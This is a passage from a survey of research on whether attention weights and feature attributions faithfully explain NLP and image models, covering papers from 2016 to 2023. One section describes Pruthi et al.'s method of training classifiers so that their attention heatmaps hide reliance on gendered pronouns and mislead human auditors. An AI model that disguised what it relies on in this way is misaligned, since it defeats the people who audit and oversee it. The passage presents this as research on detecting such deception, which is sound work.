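JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), with m = (α + α′)/2

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ). It is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when the two sets share no token. The weightings (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at that maximum. For the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Many texts in many datasets allowed alternatives close to the maximum.

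In the positive cases in the diabetes data, however, moving the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suppose that a few words in such a record are nearly conclusive by themselves. That fits the arithmetic above, where an average close to the highest value leaves little room to change the weights without changing the average.

The permutation test provides stronger evidence than the adversarial search. Adversarial weights can exist even when the weights matter a great deal, as in the three-token example, where most shuffles of (0.5, 0.5, 0) would change the output. But if shuffling rarely changes the output, the values at the different positions must be much alike. A score of 0.01 corresponds to an average of about −4.6. If the BiLSTM encodes the same verdict at every position, with each value near −4.6, any weighting will give about 0.01, and a heatmap that highlights "waste"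 shows a weighting that has no effect on the answer. The permutation test detects this situation, while the adversarial search cannot distinguish it from one where the weights matter but a different set happens to give the same output.

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not meaningfully explain predictions, and that researchers should stop treating it as if it did. They also listed some caveats. The trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. A prediction might also have several plausible explanations, in which case they would want the model to highlight all of them. Finally, they admitted that how strong the correlations should be is subjective.

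### Serrano and Smith's erasure tests

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently held attention to a lower standard. They tested only whether it picks out the important hidden states among those the attention layer receives, not whether it picks out the important words. If attention failed this test too, the encoder's mixing of words could not be the only reason for its failure.

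Their method sets one or more attention weights to zero, scales up the rest so they add up to one again, and reruns the last layer. Without the scaling, the weighted sum would shrink toward zero in a way that did not happen in training. They used models with five or ten possible answers, which sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some computed their final attention over all the words of a text, and others over its sentences.

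Serrano and Smith report that in the sentence-based models with a recurrent encoder, erasing the highest weight changed the decision for 9.2 percent of Yahoo texts and for 14.4 percent of IMDB, 10.3 percent of Amazon and 10.4 percent of Yelp reviews. Erasing a random weight instead changed between 1.8 and 5.4 percent of decisions. The top weight therefore carries some information, but in at least 85 percent of cases the decision stayed the same without it, even though most of these texts had only a handful of sentences. Redundancy probably accounts for part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

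To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith erased hidden states one after another, from the top of a ranking downward, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random ranking, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with ranking by the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually needed fewer erasures than the random ranking. But in every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the texts.

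Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign. In the three-token example with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), erasing the first token lowers the average from 1 to 0, and erasing the second raises it to 2. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that these two equally weighted tokens have opposite effects. Erasing tokens in order of attention weight will sometimes remove evidence against the model's decision and make that decision firmer. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance was fairly strict, tied to the answer the model gave, and that another definition might count a push toward any answer.

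Their results on different encoders do not depend on this. Models that used a recurrent encoder and computed attention over hundreds of words often kept the same decision until a very large fraction of the hidden states had been removed, well beyond those with high weights. Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder and sooner still with no encoder, where attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations showed a similar contrast between the BiLSTM and the averaging encoder, using a different method and mostly different data. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words across many positions.

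Even so, they did not attribute the problem entirely to the encoder, because other orderings often ranked the hidden states themselves better than attention did. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, and limited this claim to text classification and the final attention layer.

### A blog post and a revised preprint

The first public reply to *Attention is not Explanation* was a Medium post by Pinter, with the same title as the later paper *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wiegreffe summarised the post in their joint talk. Pinter argued that "explanation" can mean many things, and that people explaining their own behaviour often invent a plausible story. He objected that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that the experiments lacked baselines. He also argued that weights inserted by hand into a trained model differ from weights that a model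 could have learned.

Jain replied in a post that he and Wallace had assumed that any explanation method must be faithful, and had not made that clear enough. He agreed that a long tail of unimportant words can lower a rank correlation. He also accepted that researchers should study the attention mechanism as a whole, but asked why they then print heatmaps for a handful of examples. He replied to the argument that an output may have several valid causes by saying that a reader would still need to be able to tell from attention which one the model used.

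According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, this discussion led Jain and Wallace to upload a revised preprint, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's published reply addresses that revision. Jain and Wallace kept the title and conclusion, but they now derived their requirements from the assumption that attention provides a *faithful* explanation, rather than just "an explanation" as in the conference version. They also changed the claim that alternative weights "often have no effect" on the output to "often have modest effects". They discussed the noise that irrelevant words add to Kendall's τ, and conceded that attention might agree with other measures on only the top few words.

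### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter presented their published reply in Hong Kong in November 2019. In it, they drop one of the blog post's complaints and now find the correlation experiments "convincing". They instead raise two objections to the altered weights.

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections is that the attention distribution "is not a primitive". A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using a layer trained with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected that layer when they searched for alternative weights. They also searched separately for each text, so the alternatives didn't come from a single model. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a proper adversary must be a complete model that produces different attention across the whole dataset.

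Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that attention offers *an* explanation, and the existence of another does not make it false. An average IMDB review gives the model 179 weights to combine into one number, so they find it "no surprise" that other sets of weights yield nearly the same prediction.

The second objection is valid but limited. In the three-token example, a model that used the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) got its answer from the first two tokens, regardless of what (0, 0, 1) would have produced. But the objection works better against the adversarial search than against the permutation test. When random shuffles leave the output unchanged, hardly any choice of weights would have changed the answer, which is a more serious problem than the original weights not being unique.

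### Tests with equal weights and new training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, restricted to BiLSTM models and two-class tasks. In the first, they retrained the model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. If the model does just as well, the attention layer was not contributing much, and its weights can hardly explain anything.

They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1. Equal weights lowered F1 on diabetes (0.775 to 0.706), anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and IMDB (0.902 to 0.879). F1 fell less on SST (0.831 to 0.822), 20 Newsgroups (0.942 to 0.934) and AG News, a news-topic dataset (0.964 to 0.960). They excluded both news datasets from further tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

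This removes some of the most striking evidence from the original paper, since 20 Newsgroups had the lowest correlations among the two-class tasks. It is less reassuring for people who use heatmaps, because a model trained on 20 Newsgroups still produces sharp-looking attention weights. The heatmap doesn't show that the model could do without them, so a reader would have to retrain the model with equal weights to find out.

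Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight models that differed only in their random seeds. Attention normally varies somewhat between such models, so an adversarial result should exceed that variation to be impressive. On the SST dataset, the attention weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes dataset, the weights for texts labeled negative for the disease differed considerably from one training run to the next, so Wiegreffe and Pinter found the large divergences that Jain and Wallace had reported there less remarkable.

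The same variation can also count against attention as an explanation. If retraining a model changes its heatmaps but not its answers, either the models compute the same answers in different ways or the heatmaps don't show how the answers are computed. The seed test doesn't show which is true. In the 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe themselves say that one possible reading of high variance between seeds is that the results do not support attention as a faithful explanation.

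### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights contain information about words. They built a simpler network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), that processes each word without access to its neighbours. They then fixed its attention weights to values taken from another source and trained the rest of the network. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

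| Source of the MLP's weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the MLP performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore cannot be arbitrary, because they helped a model that has no access to context. Weights from an adversarial model mostly did badly, and on SST and IMDB they did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the one exception, Anemia, to its data, in which most cases are positive and contain a few telltale words, so the adversary's weights stayed closer to the original ones than on the other datasets.

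The result shows that ordinary BiLSTM attention tends to fall on words that are informative about the right answer, which makes it useful to a second model. It leaves open whether the attention is faithful, meaning whether the BiLSTM reached its own answer through those words. A person who underlined the emotional words in each review might also guide the MLP well without explaining anything about the BiLSTM.

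The failure of the adversarial weights is also weaker evidence than it seems. The adversary is trained to move its weights away from the original ones, and so away from informative words, yet it classifies the texts about as well as the original model. Its encoder must therefore be carrying the information to the positions of uninformative words. A reader who saw only its heatmaps would misjudge which words mattered, which is the mistake Jain and Wallace warned about.

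### The trained adversary

That adversary is the fourth test, and it meets the demand that a whole model should stand behind the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter took a trained base model b and trained a second model a, with its own encoder and attention layer, to minimise

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

summed over the texts in each training batch. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' predicted probabilities, so the first term rewards the same answers. The second rewards different attention, and λ sets how much that counts. At λ = 0 the adversary merely imitates the base model.

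They raised λ step by step and plotted the difference in predictions against the difference in attention. Before giving the results, they explained how to read the plot. The curve is convex if predictions stay nearly the same while attention changes a lot, which supports the claim that attention is not explanation, and concave if predictions change after only a small shift in attention, which counts against it.

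Most of the curves were convex, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this "does lend support" to the claim that attention scores are easy to manipulate. The concession looks substantial in light of their full results. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, near the maximum of 0.693, with an F1 of 0.905 against the base model's 0.902. On SST, they could increase the divergence almost as much as they liked without making the predictions any worse. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, though a model at 0.409 still scored 0.775. The curve closest to concave was for the positive diabetes cases, which had also resisted Jain and Wallace's changes.

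The reply does show that searching for alternative attention weights one text at a time overstates how much the weights can change without affecting the output. That search changed attention more, while changing the output less, than any of the trained adversaries did, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the resulting picture "a considerable exaggeration". They illustrate this with a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances". The text-by-text search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept more than a tenth of the weight on each of several words. In the slides for their conference talk, they also label a slow rise in prediction difference as a result that "does not support use of attention weights for faithful explanation".

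### Disagreements of fact and of definition

By the end of 2019, the two papers agreed on more facts than their titles suggest. BiLSTM attention correlates weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Even complete trained models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. How much the weights can differ depends on the dataset, and the trained weights are not arbitrary. The remaining factual dispute was about how far attention can change before predictions suffer, which anyone can settle for a given model by training an adversary.

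Much of the rest of the exchange concerned the meaning of "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that if an explanation need only be plausible, the existence of alternatives is no objection to attention, and the right test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do. If an explanation must show which inputs were responsible for the output, they accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement. Attention analysis does not, by this standard, explain a model that can produce several diverse sets of weights for the same prediction.

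Jain had already said that he and Wallace meant faithfulness, so the appeal to plausibility does not answer their argument. The reply's distinction between *an* explanation and *the* explanation is stronger. Faithfulness concerns what the model did on a given text, and the actual weights can be an accurate account of that even if other weights would have led to the same answer. But defending attention as *an* explanation in this sense requires showing that the model's answer did depend on the highlighted words. The guided MLP does not show this. Serrano and Smith's erasure tests come closer because they intervene on the weights the model used, but they test its dependence on hidden states rather than on the words themselves.

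The two sides also disagreed about what attention was supposed to explain. Jain and Wallace criticized the heatmap over words, because that was what papers printed and readers saw. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended a component that computes an easily understood weighting of hidden states. Both can be right, since the weighting may correctly describe one step of the calculation while a heatmap of it over the words misleads readers.

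In 2020 Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that nobody could be sure what attention weights reveal about models in general, and advised researchers to test each task and dataset separately. At the joint talk three years later, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They also agreed that, because there is no ground truth, researchers who evaluate faithfulness have to convince their audience that their criteria are meaningful.

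By then most language models were transformers, which compute attention many times instead of once before the last layer. The speakers counted about 160,000 sets of weights in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model reading 100 tokens, one for each token in each of 40 attention heads in each of 40 layers. They judged that attention was "no longer very useful for instance-level explanations" on the tasks researchers now cared about, though still important for understanding how transformers work.

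## Definitions, benchmarks and disagreeing methods, 2019 to 2024

The 2019 debate over whether attention weights count as explanations was never settled. Over the next few years, some researchers studied the question on other tasks, while others abandoned attention for methods designed to score words. Those methods also needed tests, which soon had similar problems.

### Attention in tasks with two texts

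Most of the evidence in the exchange came from classifiers that read a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that attention does too little in such models to be worth interpreting. They retrained models with equal attention weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done, but added tasks that involve comparing two texts or translating English into German.

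On IMDB film reviews, equal weights lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 89.9 percent. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 75.7 to 33.9 percent. The score on one translation dataset dropped by a third.

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models compute the weights. In a single-text classifier, a word's attention score depends only on its own hidden state. They call this a gate, a component that controls how much of each state passes through, and conclude that its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. In the two-text models, the score for each premise word also depends on a summary of the hypothesis.

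But a gate that shuts out every word except "waste" is still informative, because it shows what the last layer received. The collapse on SNLI also has a simpler explanation. In the basic model they describe, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise states, so the hypothesis can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Fixing the weights hides the hypothesis from the classifier, and the resulting 33.9 percent is about what guessing among three answers achieves. This design therefore needs attention, but that does not show that the premise words with the highest weights decided the answer.

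### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants the heatmap to mislead. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and trained classifiers with an extra penalty

R = −λ log(1 − A)

where A is the total attention on those words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches 1. Nothing stops the classifier from using the words, provided it can do so with little attention.

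The clearest result comes from a constructed task in which pronouns alone determined whether a biography counted as female or male. Without the pronouns, a BiLSTM got 63.3 percent right. With them, it got everything right and put 96.8 percent of its attention on the pronouns. A training penalty on attention to the pronouns reduced that share to almost nothing, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent, so the model must still have been using them. A BiLSTM can do this because the hidden states of neighbouring words also carry information about the pronoun. A simpler model that keeps words separate reached 99.2 percent accuracy with 0.8 percent of its attention on the pronouns. Such models tend to enlarge the vectors for the penalized words, because a vector a hundred times longer contributes as much with a hundredth of the weight.

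Training a model to hide its reliance on certain words sometimes reduced its accuracy. When Pruthi and colleagues added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent.

Pruthi et al. also showed people attention heatmaps from a classifier that relied partly on gender to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. People found the heatmaps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, which had moved attention away from its original position without regard to where it went, less believable than Pruthi et al.'s manipulated heatmaps, which convinced them that the classifier ignored gender. An auditor therefore cannot rely on attention weights from a developer with something to hide. The experiment is weaker evidence against attention weights in ordinary models, because without the penalty for attending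 to gendered pronouns, the BiLSTM put nearly all its attention on the pronouns it needed.

### Saliency methods in place of attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the effort to defend attention as an explanation. Most papers in the dispute were about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and their implied reader was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods were designed to identify those words. Gradient methods follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step of it, after the model has already combined information from different words. Researchers had even used gradients to evaluate attention, so they might as well use the gradients themselves, which take one line of code to compute.

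Bastings and Filippova do not endorse a particular method, and they concede that one score per word is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". They also distinguish sensitivity, which plain gradients measure, from contribution (their term is saliency), which gradient times input and integrated gradients measure.

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the saliency methods that might replace attention agree with each other. It compared five attribution methods and a summary of attention on DistilBERT, a small transformer. The methods included two versions of SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over the combinations of other features it could join. On IMDB, Kendall's τ was only 0.11 between LIME and integrated gradients, and 0.07 between LIME and DeepLIFT, which scores words by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference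 input. It was 0.55 between integrated gradients and the version of SHAP built on integrated gradients. Attention's correlations with the five methods ranged from 0.13 to 0.25, no lower than many of the correlations among the methods themselves.

This undermines Jain and Wallace's requirement that attention agree with other measures, because LIME and integrated gradients would also have failed it on this model. It does not show that attention is a faithful explanation, since all the methods could be wrong. Neely and colleagues advise researchers to stop evaluating attention by rank correlation and to have people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the intended use. Their results support abandoning rank correlation, but the proposed replacement tests whether explanations are plausible to people, not whether they are faithful to the model.

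In 2022, Bibal and colleagues listed 28 works in the debate, many by researchers who did not cite contributions from other areas. Some had tried to improve attention as an explanation. Tutek and Šnajder, for example, traced the problem to input tokens that all have roughly the same influence on the prediction, and obtained more faithful weights by training hidden states to stay closer to the words they represent. Meister and colleagues found that concentrating attention on fewer words lowered its agreement with other methods, although many researchers assume it makes attention easier to interpret. Work on transformers found attention heads that track grammatical relations, such as a verb and its object. These findings help to explain a model in general, but the 2019 dispute was about explaining single outputs.

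### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued in 2020 that researchers were asking for the wrong kind of verdict. Besides separating faithfulness from plausibility, they looked at how others tested faithfulness and found three assumptions, which authors rarely stated:

- The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is then unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary supplies counterexamples of this kind.
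- According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, one text at a time, relies on this.
- The linearity assumption says that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Erasure tests depend on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumptions are true, but simple cases contradict at least two of them. If "waste" and "minutes" always occur together in film reviews, a classifier that looks for "waste" and another that looks for "minutes" will give the same answers for different reasons, and a faithful method should explain them differently. The phrase "not bad" contradicts the linearity assumption, because the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

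Since the assumptions never hold completely, a critic can always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought researchers had made a habit of doing so. Like Rudin, they held that every explanation must deviate from its model somewhere, though their reason was that explanations lose information. They called a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Their argument shows that an explanation shorter than the computation must be incomplete. It is less convincing as a case that the explanation must be false somewhere, because a summary can leave things out without misstating anything.

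They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input but not others. They left it to future work to find a formula for measuring faithfulness and to decide how much is enough.

### ERASER's two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, offered a common benchmark with numerical scores. It collects seven datasets, among them film reviews and reports of medical trials, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. Overlap with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark reruns the model on altered text and computes

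comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

where p is the probability of the answer that the model gave for the full text.

Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.40 once the tester deletes the rationale, and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, a large drop. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original probability.

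A rationale can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review contains both "a waste of time" and "I left early", and either is enough for 0.90, a rationale with only the first phrase has an ideal sufficiency of 0 but also a comprehensiveness of 0. It names a real cause and omits another. Length matters as well, since a rationale that copies the whole review is perfectly sufficient and explains nothing. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words and average the results. On the film reviews they obtained:

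| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed more closely than LIME with the passages people had marked, but LIME did better on both faithfulness scores. Jacovi and Goldberg had described this gap between plausibility and faithfulness. LIME may have an advantage on the faithfulness scores, though, because it fits its word scores to the model's outputs on altered texts, and the benchmark also tests on altered texts.

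The benchmark exempts models that first extract a passage and then classify that passage alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as faithful by construction, since the classifier receives only that passage. But this guarantee does not cover the extractor, which could infer the answer from the full text and then pick words that signal it to the classifier. The passage would not reveal this. DeYoung and colleagues said they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

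### Deletion and retraining

The drop to 0.40 in the worked case may reflect the damage to the text as well as the loss of the rationale. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of such damage on images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour cut their network's accuracy from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information had survived, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

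The ROAR benchmark (for "remove and retrain") ranks the pixels of every training and test image by the method under examination, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch. A method scores better the more accuracy falls. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, a ranking that put the useless features first looked good without retraining, because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until the useless features were gone.

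In ROAR's tests on three image datasets, the best-known methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random rankings and usually did worse. Averaging the maps from noisy copies of an image, as ordinary SmoothGrad does, did not help. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

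Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar images, but the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the original network ignored them. Suppose a network diagnoses arthritis from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray, and a faithful map highlights the tag. After the tester removes the tag, a new network can learn to diagnose from the knee instead, so accuracy stays high and ROAR rates the map as bad.

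The benchmark also gives better scores to blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar colours, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps, but not a region that a smooth map removes entirely. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning variants tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested whether smoothness helps by smoothing one method's maps, which brought its ROAR result level with the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and a related metric, ROAD. A later version lists studies up to 2025 that rely on ROAR and still calls the choice of metric contentious. Some current rankings of attribution methods may therefore partly reflect how smooth the maps are.

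### The disagreement problem

People who use explanation methods at work rarely have a benchmark to consult. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where two methods disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against the denial.

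The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and hardly any compared the raw scores. Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on these concerns. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Signed rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position and sign in both lists. If one method lists +waste, +minutes, −funny and another lists +waste, −funny, +minutes, feature agreement is 1 and signed rank agreement is ⅓.

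For a network that sorted news texts by topic, signed rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored large patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. On the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. This split matches the distinction Bastings and Filippova drew between sensitivity and contribution. Both sets of results may have been right, but a data scientist who does not know what each method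 measures will still see a contradiction.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce the conflicts users face, but training for agreement does not make it better evidence that the explanations are faithful.

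### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from a feature's score about how the model would respond if that feature changed. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital might want to know whether its model responds to a watermark on the X-ray.

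Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, in the same sense as for integrated gradients, if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

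Even in a model with one feature, a score that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever f does in between. The function f(x) = x gets a score of 1, and increasing the feature would raise its output. Another function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = ½, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. It also gets a score of 1, but increasing the feature would lower its output.

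The general statement concerns any rule for deciding, from the score, between two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all possible models that rise there, that the rule answers "rising". Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all that fall, that it answers "falling". Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½ and so already reaches this limit. No rule can guarantee anything better.

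The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must also contain functions that behave either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

The words "lowest probability" matter here because some possible networks will defeat any given rule, but training might seldom produce them. For the simple family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score contradicts the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but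 every method was near chance on images. However, the image experiments tested the effects of changing single pixels, which few people who look at a saliency map want to know.

The theorem does not apply in several cases. Gradients reliably show the effect of sufficiently small changes, and all the usual methods work on linear models. A user can also change the feature and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, without false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

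The theorem also doesn't affect the question integrated gradients was designed to answer, which is how much each feature contributed to the difference from the baseline. Problems arise when someone reads these contributions as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival measure.

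*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result and describes it as bleaker than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Unlike their paper, it also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Developers often want attributions for debugging, especially for finding shortcuts that nobody suspected a model had learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether attributions help with this by building networks with known shortcuts. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network could identify the age group from the tag alone. Other networks learned to rely on a striped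 pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to other X-rays. They classed the network as spurious if this switched its answer to the tagged group more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if every shortcut did so less than 10 percent of the time.

When an image contained the tag, a spurious network's saliency maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their structural similarity to a map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a developer who saw a highlighted tag could easily raise a false alarm. No attribution method reliably revealed the blur.

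A developer who does not suspect the tag may never look at an image that contains one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean X-rays and concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. This evidence is hard to interpret. The maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. But noise could account for the difference, as Binder and colleagues showed for the randomization tests, and a developer would have no normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations on unknown shortcuts, and its subtitle gives the milder conclusion that some "May be Effective".

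The study's experiment with 200 people is more informative. Participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For classifiers with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, so the maps made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. A warning about possible shortcuts left the SmoothGrad median at 3. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both the warning and TCAV, which measures how much a chosen concept affects the prediction. TCAV requires the user to name the concept first, so it cannot find a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

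## Written rationales before chain-of-thought, 2016 to 2023

Attribution methods explain a model after it has been trained. Researchers have also trained models to give a reason along with each answer. Some of these models select a passage from the input and predict from that passage alone. Others write their reasons in free text, which can include words and knowledge that are not in the input.

### Predicting from selected words

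In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built a two-part model that predicts a beer's star ratings from a written review. One part, the generator, selects words from the review, and the other, the encoder, predicts the ratings using only those words. For a beer rated five stars for its look, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

Nobody tells the generator which words to pick. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise

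cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where x is the review, y holds the true ratings and enc(z, x) is the prediction from the selected words. The first term penalises wrong ratings and the second long selections. The third penalises scattered selections by counting the places where a selection starts or stops. An average review has about 145 words and so more than 10⁴³ possible selections. Training can only sample a few of them, which makes the search noisy, as *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points out.

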